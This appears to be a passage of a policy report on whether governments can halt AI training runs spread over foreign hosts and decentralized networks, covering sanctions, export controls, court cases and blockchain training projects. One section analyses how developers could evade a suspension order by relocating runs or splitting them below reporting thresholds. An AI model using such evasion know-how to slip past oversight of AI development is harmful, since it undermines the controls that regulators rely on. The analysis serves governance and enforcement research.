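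Sanctions law goes further. Section 1705 of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) makes it unlawful to violate a sanctions order, attempt or conspire to do so, or "cause a violation". The Treasury's regulations typically also prohibit transactions that evade or avoid the sanctions. Foreign companies can break these rules by involving Americans. In 2017 the Singapore company CSE Global and a subsidiary agreed to pay about $12 million over dollar payments connected with Iranian contracts. The subsidiary had sent the payments through U.S. banks, which caused the banks to break the sanctions.

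Sanctions can also bind many hosts without naming any of them. If the Treasury puts a company on its main blacklist, no American person or business may deal with it without a Treasury license. A blacklisted developer with accounts at three American cloud providers would lose all three, because each provider would be separately required to stop serving it, including through branches abroad.

IEEPA is much less useful against an American developer, since it allows the president to act only against a threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. It also bars controls on "informational materials". The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that a model and its answers may qualify, and Legion LegalTech made that argument in its suit. Computing services for a run raise a separate question, and Treasury sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services.

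### Hosts in other countries

Suppose an American developer trains one model at three sites. A is in Virginia. B is in Finland but belongs to an American cloud company. C belongs to a company in the United Arab Emirates that has no offices or customers in the United States. An American order could have these effects:

| Addressee | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Stops | Stops | Stops |
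| The owner of A | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| The American owner of B | Continues | Stops, unless local law forbids it | Continues |
| The owner of C | Continues | Continues | Stops only if the owner chooses to obey |

The first row assumes that the developer obeys, and needs no help from a foreign government. A U.S. court can order a person under its authority to stop doing something in another country. In *Steele v. Bulova Watch* (1952), the Supreme Court held that a U.S. court could hear a case against an American who sold counterfeit Bulova watches in Mexico and could order him to stop selling them there. A developer can usually end its part of a run from its own offices, without anyone entering a foreign building.

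Courts have also given global orders to companies that had done nothing wrong. In the Canadian case *Google v. Equustek* (2017), a distributor called Datalink had sold another firm's technology as its own. Datalink ignored court orders, left British Columbia and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google removed 345 of its web pages from search results on google.ca, but Datalink moved its sales to new pages. The trial court then ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order by seven votes to two. Google was not a defendant in the original case, but it did business in British Columbia, and the majority thought only a global order would be effective.

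The two dissenting judges objected that Google had not helped Datalink disobey any order and that the injunction had not been shown to work, since buyers could still find the websites in other ways. A cloud company could make similar arguments if a court ordered it to cut off a developer that had two other hosts. But the courts turned to Google because Datalink had vanished and nobody could enforce an order against it. A large AI developer has offices and staff, so a court would have less reason to start with its hosts.

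By the same reasoning, a Canadian court could order a cloud company with Canadian business to close an account that runs on computers in Finland. But Site C's owner has no American business through which a U.S. court could put pressure on it, though it probably has American chips.

U.S. export rules still apply to those chips abroad. They cover American-made goods wherever they are, as well as some foreign-made goods that rely on American technology or equipment. They apply to exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to Huawei. The drives were made abroad, but the rules covered them because American equipment was used to make them.

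The license requirement for advanced AI chips formally applies worldwide. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that since May 2025 the U.S. government has enforced it only for certain groups of countries, including China, Russia and several Middle Eastern states such as the United Arab Emirates. Companies located elsewhere can also need a license if their headquarters are in China or another country under a U.S. arms embargo.

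C's owner would need a license to get advanced chips, and Commerce can suspend or revoke one without notice. This could stop new deliveries, but chips already delivered would keep working. The rules mainly control who receives chips, and renting them remotely does not count as receiving them. BIS moved closer to regulating training itself in May 2025, when it warned that exporters may need a license if they know that a foreign cloud will use the chips to train models for Chinese customers and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning covers particular customers and uses, so it gives Commerce no general power to stop a training run abroad.

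Commerce has a harsher tool in the temporary denial order, which cuts a company off from goods under U.S. export rules for up to 180 days at a time and forbids others to service the goods it already has. In April 2022 it issued these orders against Aeroflot and two other Russian airlines that had flown American-made aircraft in violation of the rules. Aeroflot kept flying, mainly within Russia. A data center without spare parts or software support would probably also keep running, perhaps long enough to finish a run with 60 days left. Commerce would also have to show that the order was needed to prevent an imminent violation of export rules, and training a dangerous model is not in itself such a violation.

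### When the host country's law conflicts

An order to a foreign host can require something that the host's own country forbids. The Canadian Supreme Court anticipated this in *Equustek* and told Google that it could ask for the order to be changed if it had evidence that removing the search results would break another country's law. Google then went to a federal court in California, which ruled that U.S. law protected it and blocked enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States. In 2018 a British Columbia court still refused to change the order, because the American ruling had not established that removing the results would be illegal in the United States.

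Some countries forbid companies to comply with certain foreign measures. The EU's Blocking Statute prohibits European companies from complying with listed U.S. sanctions, mainly on Cuba and Iran. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the statute in 2021, after Telekom Deutschland had ended phone and internet contracts with Bank Melli Iran, which was on the American blacklist. It held that the prohibition can apply even if no American authority has contacted the company, and that such a cancellation can be void. The court also told judges to weigh the losses the company would suffer by keeping the contracts, and Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The statute would not protect a training run from an American law on AI training unless the EU added that law to its list. China's 2021 rules are more flexible, because its commerce ministry can forbid Chinese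 companies to obey any foreign measure that it considers an unjustified extension of another country's law.

These conflicts mostly affect orders to hosts. A Finnish data center that cuts off a customer may break a contract or a blocking law, whereas a developer that stops using the data center usually only has to keep paying for it.

An order to an American developer does not bind the foreign government. If the run used DiLoCo, that government could order the local host to copy the weights before the developer erased them. It could then continue training on its own chips, and the original order would not apply to that work.

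## Can a run with no central operator be stopped?

Each of the best-documented networks still depends on a company, a few individuals or a hosting service, and an order to the right one would end the run, pause it or drive contributors away. This dependence is weaker in some projects, so stopping a run may take several orders instead of one. A network whose participants handled every task among themselves might be able to keep training with nobody able to stop it.

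### The "no off-switch" argument

In a true peer-to-peer network, as Kryś and colleagues describe it, no central server would combine the updates and no organization would assign the work. A new computer would join without anyone's approval, and other participants would check its cryptographic proof that it had done its share of the work. Participants would combine their updates directly with one another. If one dropped out, the others would reorganize and give its replacement the weights and instructions. A regulator would find many participants but no one responsible for the whole run.

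The argument extends to finished models. Anyone can copy an openly released model, but serving it to many people takes specialized chips, most of them in data centers that a government can find. Kryś and colleagues think a peer-to-peer network might remove that opportunity to intervene too, by spreading the serving over its members. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents the loss of control over computing power as a goal. It argues that networks of small actors could train capable models outside centralized infrastructure if training can be divided into pieces small enough for consumer machines.

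A run with no central operator depends on participants being able to check strangers' work. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* calls practical verification an open problem. Two identical chips can get slightly different results from the same calculation because rounding depends on the order of the additions, and the differences build up over billions of operations. Psyche, a training network run by Nous Research, therefore has a second machine repeat some of the work and tests whether the two results are close enough, rather than identical. If the test is too strict, it rejects honest contributors, but loosening it too much lets an attacker steer the model a little at a time.

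In Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues used a scoring program called a validator to check participants' updates. It measures the model's loss on a small batch of text, applies one participant's update and measures again. An honest update should lower the loss more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text, for example by 0.010 compared with 0.004. If the two numbers were reversed, the participant might have copied someone else's update, and would get a negative score. This made it possible to admit strangers, but it also meant that updates were scored centrally.

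### Who controls the existing networks

The four projects below divide the work differently:

| Task | INTELLECT-1 | Psyche's test network | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts the run | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Covenant AI | Pluralis |
| Admits computers | Prime Intellect | Nous Research, from an approved list | Open to anyone; the validator picks whose updates count | Pluralis |
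| Combines updates | The contributors' machines | The contributors' machines | The contributors' machines, through Cloudflare storage | Pluralis's machines |
| Rewards contributors | Nobody; they lent their machines | Nous Research promises "incentive mechanisms" | The Bittensor blockchain, in tokens | Pluralis, in leaderboard points |
| Holds the weights | Every node | Every node, with copies on Hugging Face | Every participant, with copies on Hugging Face | Each worker has one stage; Pluralis stores all of them |

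A company started each of these runs and chose the model and the data. *The Next Phase of Psyche*, from Nous Research, claims that contracts on the Solana blockchain coordinate the runs with "no human intermediary", but it also lists the models that Nous Research has decided to train next. Covenant AI adjusted its run during training. It held the learning rate flat for 13,500 steps in the middle because too few participants had joined to finish on schedule, and near the end it cut the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 when progress stalled. An order to the organizer would stop these decisions but would not switch off anyone else's machines, so the participants might still finish the run on its existing schedule, probably with a worse model.

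Closing admissions would shrink a network gradually, but removing enough computers would pause a Psyche run abruptly. Psyche's coordinator is a smart contract, a program that the computers of a blockchain run jointly. The contract keeps the list of participants and pauses training if their number falls below a minimum. If the minimum were 12 and 15 computers were training, removing four would pause the run until another joined. The participants would have saved a checkpoint first, so they would lose little work. They would also be easy to find while Nous Research approves them. According to Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*, the computers for a test in 2024 came from Oracle, Northern Data, Lambda Labs, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster, so letters to five suppliers would have reached them all.

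Removing individual participants would have disrupted Covenant-72B much less than cutting off the exchange of updates, because the run always had slightly more participants than it used, and a spare quickly replaced anyone who left. Each participant uploaded its updates to its own storage account at Cloudflare, and the others downloaded the updates the validator chose. If Cloudflare had closed the accounts, the participants could have kept training separately, but they could not have combined their work until they switched to another storage company. Losing the validator would have had the same effect until someone started a new one.

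Pluralis admitted every worker to Pluralis-8B, did the averaging and stored the checkpoints. According to Pluralis' *Contributor Join Flow*, its authorization service turns newcomers away when the network is full. Pluralis' *Training Architecture* describes another central service, the Metadata Store, where workers register, report their progress and find partners for averaging. Without it, workers would probably lose track of one another and training would break down.

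Pluralis also supplied most of the computing power, with a 92% share on its live dashboard in May 2026. The network's total was about 28,400 trillion operations per second, the peak speed of roughly 29 H100s, so outside contributors were providing the equivalent of two or three. Their share may have been larger at other times, since 330 contributors took part over the whole run. But if Pluralis had withdrawn its machines that day, the remaining machines would have needed about 12 times as long to do the same training, even with every other service still working.

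Taking down the published software or the public checkpoints would disrupt a run least. Participants already have the program and would need its publisher only to fix problems. If Hugging Face removes the weights, new participants in a Psyche run can download them from other members. Covenant AI released its intermediate checkpoints under a license that lets anyone reuse them, so a later order could not recall existing copies.

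Kryś and colleagues cautioned in 2025 that no training protocol was fully decentralized, and that still holds for these networks. Covenant-72B stopped requiring approval for participants, and Psyche moved coordination to a contract that no single host runs, but neither did both. Prime Intellect has moved away from decentralization, training INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster.

### The dispute over Bittensor

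The Bittensor blockchain issues new tokens, called emissions, and divides them among projects called subnets, which use them to pay contributors. Covenant-72B ran on Subnet 3. On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending emissions to the company's subnets. He also claimed that Steeves effectively controlled the three-person group that manages network upgrades, an arrangement he called "decentralization theatre". The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports the statement in full.

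The next day, Steeves denied having any power to suspend emissions, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets and that this had changed their emissions just as any other holder's sale would. He did not respond to the claim about upgrades. That claim matters more for a suspension order, because people who can change a network's software may be able to change who gets paid or halt a project, and a court could order them to do it.

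A subnet can also stop paying its contributors on its own. TAO Daily, a news site devoted to Bittensor, reports in *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* that Subnet 3 withheld nearly all its contributors' token rewards between training runs, when there was no work for them. If a subnet did this during a run, contributors would have little reason to stay.

Even a rumor of an order might reduce their income. Bittensor's token fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of Covenant's announcement. A partner at Bittensor Fund, an investor in the network, said that the token would "carry on fine" without Subnet 3.

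Subnet 3 survived Covenant's departure. TAO Daily's *Is Subnet 3 a Buy Right Now?* reports Steeves's claim that his side held enough tokens to move the subnet's ownership keys to developers who had already worked on it under Covenant. Four days after Covenant left, Steeves had rebuilt it as Teutonic, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer*. The subnet has since produced a 10-billion-weight model through a competition. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* explains that contributors separately train challengers from the current best version, and a challenger replaces it only if it predicts text reliably better.

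An order to Covenant AI alone might not have closed the subnet for long. But the subnet's revival doesn't show that a run in progress would survive the loss of its organizer, because Covenant-72B was already finished. The revival also depended on one well-known person, whom a court could name in an order.

Other participants in these networks are identifiable as well. Bittensor Commons (2026) names a director of the Opentensor Foundation, which supports Bittensor. Gensyn, which was among the best-funded startups in decentralized AI, has a similar structure. Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* lists a Cayman Islands foundation that looks after the network and a separate company that develops the technology under contract. Both are identifiable, though an American regulator might find the foundation harder to reach than the company.

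### What happened to Tornado Cash

The closest legal test of software without an owner involves Tornado Cash, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that pools users' cryptocurrency deposits so that outsiders cannot easily tell which depositor made which withdrawal. Its core is a set of smart contracts, and in 2020 its developers permanently gave up the power to change the main ones.

The U.S. Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder money. GitHub removed the code, the website went offline, and Circle, which issues a dollar-backed token, froze the tokens held at the sanctioned addresses. But Tornado Cash's smart contracts kept working, and people with enough technical skill could still use them without the website.

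Six users sued. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the sanctions law covered only property, and that the unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody could own them. No one could alter them or keep anyone else from using them. The judges said it was up to Congress to close the gap in the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

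Prosecutors had more success against the developers. In May 2024, a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to five years and four months for money laundering. The court rejected his defense that the software ran by itself, because he and his colleagues had designed it that way. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. Both men contested their convictions.

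The Fifth Circuit's reasoning would protect Psyche's coordinator, a Solana contract, only if nobody could change it. Developers can usually replace a Solana contract until they give up the right to do so. If the company kept that right, the government could order it to replace the contract. If the company had given it up, existing sanctions law might not reach the contract, but it would still reach the company and the owners of the computers. Congress could also write a law about training that applies whether or not the contract counts as property.

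### Why training is easier to stop than a mixer

Tornado Cash costs its developers almost nothing to keep online because users pay a small fee for each transaction, which Ethereum's computers process. A training run, by contrast, advances only while expensive chips work on it around the clock. Covenant-72B required at least eight B200 chips from each participant. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip, each participant would spend $576 a day, and the 20 whose updates counted would together spend about $11,500, so few would continue for long without pay.

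Governments have a second way to stop a run, through the payments to its contributors. If the US Treasury blacklisted the operators of a subnet, American contributors could no longer deal with them, and exchanges might refuse to trade its token. Contributors abroad could continue, but their earnings would be harder to sell.

Bitcoin shows that a ban can fail even when a network depends on expensive machines and paid participants. When China cracked down on mining in 2021, the network's computing power fell by about half. It recovered within months as miners moved abroad or expanded elsewhere.

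This kind of recovery would be harder for a training network than for Bitcoin. Any computer can instantly check a Bitcoin miner's answer, so the software pays the miner automatically. Checking a contribution to a model requires judging whether it helped, and so far someone has had to run the program that makes that judgment. If researchers found a way to verify contributions without that operator, this difference would largely disappear, and the "no off-switch" argument would become much stronger.

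### The case for decentralization

Many advocates of these networks have a financial stake in them. Alexander Long founded Pluralis, which had raised $7.6 million by mid-2025, while Nous Research had raised $50 million. In *Decentralized Training Looms*, Long (2024) predicts that without such networks, the profits from large models will go to a few already enormous companies. He wants an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" competitor, which he argues would guarantee access to good models and put idle hardware to use. *Democratizing AI* adds that concentrated development lets a closed company decide what counts as a well-aligned model.

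Kryś and colleagues, who are policy researchers, find some of this persuasive. Models that many people own could make individuals and countries less dependent on a few suppliers. The researchers see a particular advantage in privacy, because decentralized training could learn from conversations, car sensors or security cameras without the owners handing over the recordings. Several countries could also train a model together while each kept its data within its borders.

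Most of these benefits don't require a network that nobody can stop. Hospitals could train a shared model on private records with a known coordinator, and volunteers could build a public one through a nonprofit that obeys court orders. The exception is protection against powerful governments and companies, because a coordinator that can obey a legitimate order can also obey an abusive one. Someone who fears censorship more than dangerous models could reasonably prefer a network that nobody can stop.

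Long's essay also shows the drawback of that choice. He lists changing the safety profile set by a model's designers among the useful things a small network could do, and leaves the effects on AI safety for later posts. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralization is good overall. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and defenses against misuse improve.

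## Could a developer use these methods to avoid an order?

A developer could copy a run to new providers within hours, but finding thousands of available chips and a willing host would probably take much longer. It could also split a run in advance into parts too small to fall under reporting or monitoring rules. One simulation suggests that this could work for models well below the frontier, with hardware worth a few million to a few tens of millions of dollars. A run of 10^26 FLOP split this way would cost billions of dollars and produce a much weaker model than the same chips would in one data center.

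### Moving a run after an order

A developer can get around an order to one provider, cloud A, by moving the run to a new one, cloud D. This is called relocation, and it does not get around an order to the developer itself. Dividing a run among providers in advance is called compute structuring, and it is meant to keep the government from learning that there is a run to suspend.

To continue training at D, the developer needs a checkpoint there. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), which documents a set of training software, gives a checkpoint size of about 12 bytes per weight, so a model with a trillion weights would need about 12 terabytes (TB). Sending that takes about 2 hours and 40 minutes at 10 Gbps, or 27 hours at 1 Gbps. The software can load the checkpoint onto a cluster with a different number and arrangement of chips, so D's cluster doesn't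 have to match A's.

Chips are much harder to get. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* reported that OpenAI's finance chief was spending much of her time looking for last-minute computing capacity. CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, had raised prices by more than 20% and was asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one. Renting one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, its most advanced generation, cost $4.08 an hour, up from $2.75 two months earlier. Microsoft wanted Blackwell customers to rent at least 1,000 chips for a year, according to Exame's *Startups sufocadas* (2026). The market has tightened since then. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported in October that renting an H200, an older chip, cost 160% more than in January.

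If an order cut off a developer's access to 10,000 Blackwell chips with 60 days of work left, replacing them for those 60 days at $4.08 per chip per hour would cost about $59 million. If the new provider required a one-year contract, the cost would be about $357 million. The developer could not cheaply prepare by keeping an empty site on standby, at least not at Microsoft, which could take back machines left idle for a few hours.

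Large developers can get chips quickly by reassigning ones they already rent for other purposes. OpenAI closed its video app Sora partly to free computing power for other products. Smaller developers might look for capacity that other customers have reserved and aren't using. According to a report cited by Exame from Cast AI, which sells software for cutting cloud costs, thousands of organizations left 95% of their reserved GPU capacity idle. That capacity is scattered among many customers, though, so a developer would have to make many small deals to assemble 10,000 chips.

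Low-communication training makes the search easier because the replacement chips don't have to be in one building. Four groups of 2,500 chips could do the work of one group of 10,000, with a small loss of quality. A run that already uses several providers also loses less time while the developer searches. In the earlier example of four equal providers with 60 days of work left, replacing the halted one after two weeks would delay the finish by only three or four days, compared with the full two weeks for a developer whose sole provider was halted.

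New chips also need preparation before anyone can train on them. When the AI company Imbue and its supplier set up a cluster of 4,088 H100s in 511 computers, engineers had to configure each machine and the fast network between them, remove faulty hardware and diagnose common training problems. Adding a single machine to a working cluster is quicker but can still take hours, according to Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling*.

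Finally, a provider has to accept the developer as a customer. A provider that knew an order bound the developer could face the penalties for helping to disobey it. Even if an order bound only A, other providers might worry about receiving the next one.

### Chinese developers' leases abroad

Chinese companies have already moved AI work abroad on a large scale, although in response to export controls rather than a suspension order. American rules keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, so many companies rent them in other countries, and some use them for training. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Tencent has a deal with Oracle to lease 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia, and that ByteDance and Alibaba are pursuing similar long-term leases.

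A supplier can reduce the number of available hosts. According to the same report, Nvidia told its cloud partners worldwide that at least 51% of their services must go to companies that aren't Chinese. The instruction was verbal and does not affect existing leases, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. Some data centers in Southeast Asia may struggle to find enough other customers and could have to cut back. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, has held talks about renting 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe, but to serve users, not to train models.

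These companies had time to negotiate, and renting to them was generally legal. A developer under a suspension order would have weeks instead of years and would ask hosts to take a much greater legal risk. Tencent's lease is therefore better evidence that enough chips exist abroad than that a suspended developer could get them.

Moving a finished model is far easier than moving a training run. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few. If the latest checkpoint is already useful, the developer may not need to replace most of the lost chips.

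### Dividing a run before any order

The idea of structuring comes from banking, where people split a large deposit into smaller ones to stay below the amount that banks must report. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, distinguish two main ways to structure training. A developer can split a run in time, with each job starting from the previous job's weights. Under a rule covering jobs above 10^26 FLOP, a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP could become four successive jobs of 5 × 10^25. This needs no new training method, because it amounts to restarting from a checkpoint under another account. The developer can instead run the parts at the same time at different providers, and DiLoCo helps with this.

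In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), Dean Ball considered proposals that would make data centers check the identity of customers who use enough computing power to train a large model. He wrote that such a rule gives anyone who wants to avoid the check "precise instructions for how to do so", since they only need to split the training run into small enough pieces, perhaps as few as three or four.

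Ball also thinks thresholds would fail even if nobody cheated. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies. Raising the threshold would let capable models fall below it, because developers learn to get the same ability from less computation. He pointed out that 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion weights matched the original on key benchmarks. This is a good argument against relying on thresholds to identify dangerous models, but it matters less for a suspension order that names a developer and a model, which applies whatever the size of the run.

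He was unsure whether developers could split a run among data centers with different owners or different kinds of chips. Both now look possible on a small scale. Palanciyan and colleagues trained one model on supercomputers belonging to three operators, and Douillard and colleagues mixed two generations of chip in one run.

Seferis and Fist are more optimistic about enforcement. They expect fewer than ten cloud companies to be capable of hosting frontier training, and think these companies could detect structuring if they pooled their records of how much computing each customer uses. They make an exception for parallel jobs that exchange almost no data. The experiments they considered linked only four servers, and Covenant-72B has since come closer to this exception by compressing its updates 146-fold. The bigger obstacle is that cloud companies share very little of their usage records today.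 Kryś and colleagues expect structuring to be hard to detect without such sharing, but are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt it.

### What Rahman simulated

If a developer buys its own chips, no cloud company has records of their use. Rahman studied this case at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement to halt dangerous AI development. The agreement would ban pre-training above 10^24 FLOP and require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s.

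In the simulation, a well-funded developer trains a model using only clusters, called nodes, that are at or below that limit. The nodes exchange updates at 100 Mbps, about the speed of a home connection. The developer has up to 740 days while regulators search for signs of the operation. Rahman simulated only pre-training, the hardest stage to spread out, and estimated what the developer could train and what the hardware would cost, but not the developer's chance of getting caught.

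Rahman first converts the computation the chips perform into the amount that would achieve as much in a single cluster:

C(local) = C(performed) × η, where η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

Each factor is a number between 0 and 1:

- η_H is the loss from letting replicas train alone between exchanges, and costs about 2–10%.
- η_comp is the loss from compressing the updates. Rahman sets it at 0.99, based on Covenant-72B.
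- η_rep is the loss from averaging many replicas. It ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 and is the largest loss in most of the runs.
- η_act is the loss from compressing activations, and applies only when several nodes split one copy of the model between them.

A second adjustment covers the size of the model. For any amount of computation there is a best balance between the number of weights and the amount of training data. Small nodes have little memory, so the developer has to train a smaller model on far more data than is ideal, and each additional token teaches it less. Rahman multiplies by another factor, χ, to account for this:

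C(quality) = C(local) × χ

In the largest case, the chips perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations. With η at 0.39, these are worth 10^26 in a single cluster. With χ at 0.21, the model is only as good as a well-proportioned one trained with 2.1 × 10^25. The table shows this case and three smaller ones, with the operations performed calculated from Rahman's efficiency figures:

| Target (FLOP) | Nodes | Hardware cost | Operations performed | Worth in a single cluster | Worth after adjusting for model size |
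|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24, MIRI's proposed limit | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25, EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25, Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | $441 million | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26, California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Rahman estimates that training with 100 Mbps between nodes costs about three times as much as training in one cluster. The cost depends heavily on connection speed. With 1 Gbps between nodes, reaching 10^25 FLOP would cost $13 million instead of $31 million, and with 10 Mbps it would cost $2.8 billion. These figures cover chips, servers and networking, but not electricity, buildings or staff.

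Crossing a legal threshold may cost less than the table suggests, because thresholds usually count the operations performed, however inefficient they are. The $441 million configuration performs 2.5 times the number of operations in SB 53's threshold, even though the resulting model would be much weaker than that many operations would normally produce.

### Does the simulation reach the frontier?

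Rahman concludes that distributed training can produce models above every existing or proposed threshold and "as capable as current frontier models". The results support the claim about thresholds but not the claim about capability. Even the $3.8 billion model is equivalent to only 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of ordinary training, about the computation estimated for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Rahman's figure for GPT-5 is three times as high, and Epoch AI's comparison implies that the largest models of late 2025 used roughly 30 times as much.

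Rahman argues that the size adjustment is too harsh for modest over-training. Developers often train a small model for longer than is ideal because it will be cheaper to run. But the $3.8 billion model would be trained on 51 times the ideal amount of data for its size, which goes far beyond that practice.

The same hardware would train much faster in one place. The 4,706 nodes contain about 75,000 H100s. In a single cluster running at 30% of peak speed, these would perform 10^26 operations in about 52 days, and 2.1 × 10^25 in 11 days. A developer that could afford these chips would take up to two years to get a result by spreading them out that it could otherwise have in under two weeks.

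The two-year limit also assumes a world in which the proposed agreement has already slowed everyone down. Rahman takes it from a formula for the longest run worth doing:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending on AI. When they are high, a developer does better to wait for improved chips and methods. At today's rates the limit is about 4.5 months. Rahman gets 740 days by assuming that hardware improves by 6% a year, software by 50% and spending by 3%.

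A suspension order from one government would not slow developers elsewhere, so 4.5 months is probably the better guide in that case. In that time, the $31 million configuration would complete less than a fifth of its work. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in 4.5 months would take more than five times as many nodes, at over $160 million, and the added replicas would raise the cost further. Rahman says that six-month runs would still exceed the relevant thresholds "by wide margins". That is true for the limit of 10^24 FLOP, but the configuration chosen for the EU threshold needs the full two years to reach it.

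Another weakness is that the simulation extrapolates far beyond its evidence. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 replicas, but the simulation applies them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many replicas. The estimates for 10^24 FLOP are close to what has been done, since that run uses two nodes and about twice the computation of Covenant-72B. The estimates for 10^26 FLOP are for about 200 times the computation of Covenant-72B.

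Rahman describes most of these extrapolations as pessimistic, and they do look cautious on the number of replicas. The 625-node run keeps only 15% of its computation, a bigger loss than Epoch AI's "naive" sixfold penalty for 10,000 nodes. Other assumptions favor the developer. When eight nodes split a model, conservative assumptions about compressed activations leave only 56% of the computation, and at 2,000 nodes they cut the quality-adjusted result by about half.

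The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough good text. By the usual formula, using 10^26 FLOP to train a model with 180 billion weights requires more than 90 trillion tokens, six times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. Rahman acknowledges that this is more than developers have so far assembled from the open web. A developer short of data would have to repeat some of it, which would make the model somewhat worse.

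### Would anyone do it?

In March 2025, compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz called worries about decentralized training overstated in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. They wrote that only around a dozen companies owned enough data center capacity to train a frontier model, even across several sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases, and each site would still be too big to keep secret. Smaller sites, they argued, would need so much fiber between them that the construction would reveal them.

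The argument about fiber has weakened most, because it assumes heavy traffic between sites, which methods like DiLoCo avoid. Transformer reports a claim by Epoch AI's Ege Erdil that the internet is too slow and unreliable for frontier training. Covenant-72B weakens that claim too, though the model was far from the frontier. The argument about ownership is stronger, because Rahman's largest case needs $3.8 billion in hardware. Few organizations could buy that much, and Rahman agrees that private purchases on that scale are easy to detect in a market economy. Transformer adds that a shift toward reinforcement learning could make monitoring harder, but Erdil cautioned that researchers did not yet understand it well.

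According to Epoch AI, leading companies have less reason to train over the internet because they can afford more efficient data centers. Ball was also not very worried that OpenAI or another leading company would hide the scale of its training. An order changes this somewhat, since a suspended company would be choosing between an inefficient run and no run at all. Rahman expects that some developers might then pay the extra cost. But a large company also has offices and investors, and any of its thousands of employees could report an illegal run. A smaller group with less to lose seems more likely to evade an order, but it would also have less money.

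Rahman and the skeptics are partly talking about different models. Heim and Pilz are discussing frontier models, which look very hard to train in secret. MIRI wants to stop runs from 10^24 FLOP upward, and the hardware for a run at that threshold costs less than many houses in expensive cities. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a summary that preceded the paper, notes that the proposed agreement already banned splitting a run across small clusters, but raises the concern that governments might be unable to enforce the ban.

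MIRI still judges it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such an operation secret under the agreement, partly because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of nodes. That reasoning applies to the largest runs, but the 10^25 case has only 34 nodes, or perhaps five times as many under the stricter registration rule MIRI now proposes, and a small trusted team could maintain them. MIRI's judgment also depends on governments having located most of the world's AI chips when the agreement began, which they have not done.

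Mueller, whom Ansari presents as the strongest skeptic, raises the broadest doubt. Mueller regards AI compute as "just distributed computing" and thinks that governing it would require total control of the infrastructure, which is unrealistic at best. That would be a serious problem for a government trying to prevent every prohibited run in the world, but stopping one known company requires much less control.

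Evasion would also get cheaper over time for a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a fixed level falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At the slowest of those rates, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 10^25 in two years and move from Rahman's $3.8 billion case to the $31 million one. If an agreement slowed software progress to the 50% a year that Rahman assumes, the same drop would take between five and six years.

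## What would make an order effective against a run spread over many sites?

An order works best if it binds the developer, covers the model's weights wherever they are, and reaches every known host within the same hour. That is nearly enough if the developer obeys, but if the developer hides some sites, the authorities have to find them before they can stop the training there. Today's tools could help find rented chips and very large runs, but would probably miss a few dozen small clusters that the developer owns.

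### What to name in the order

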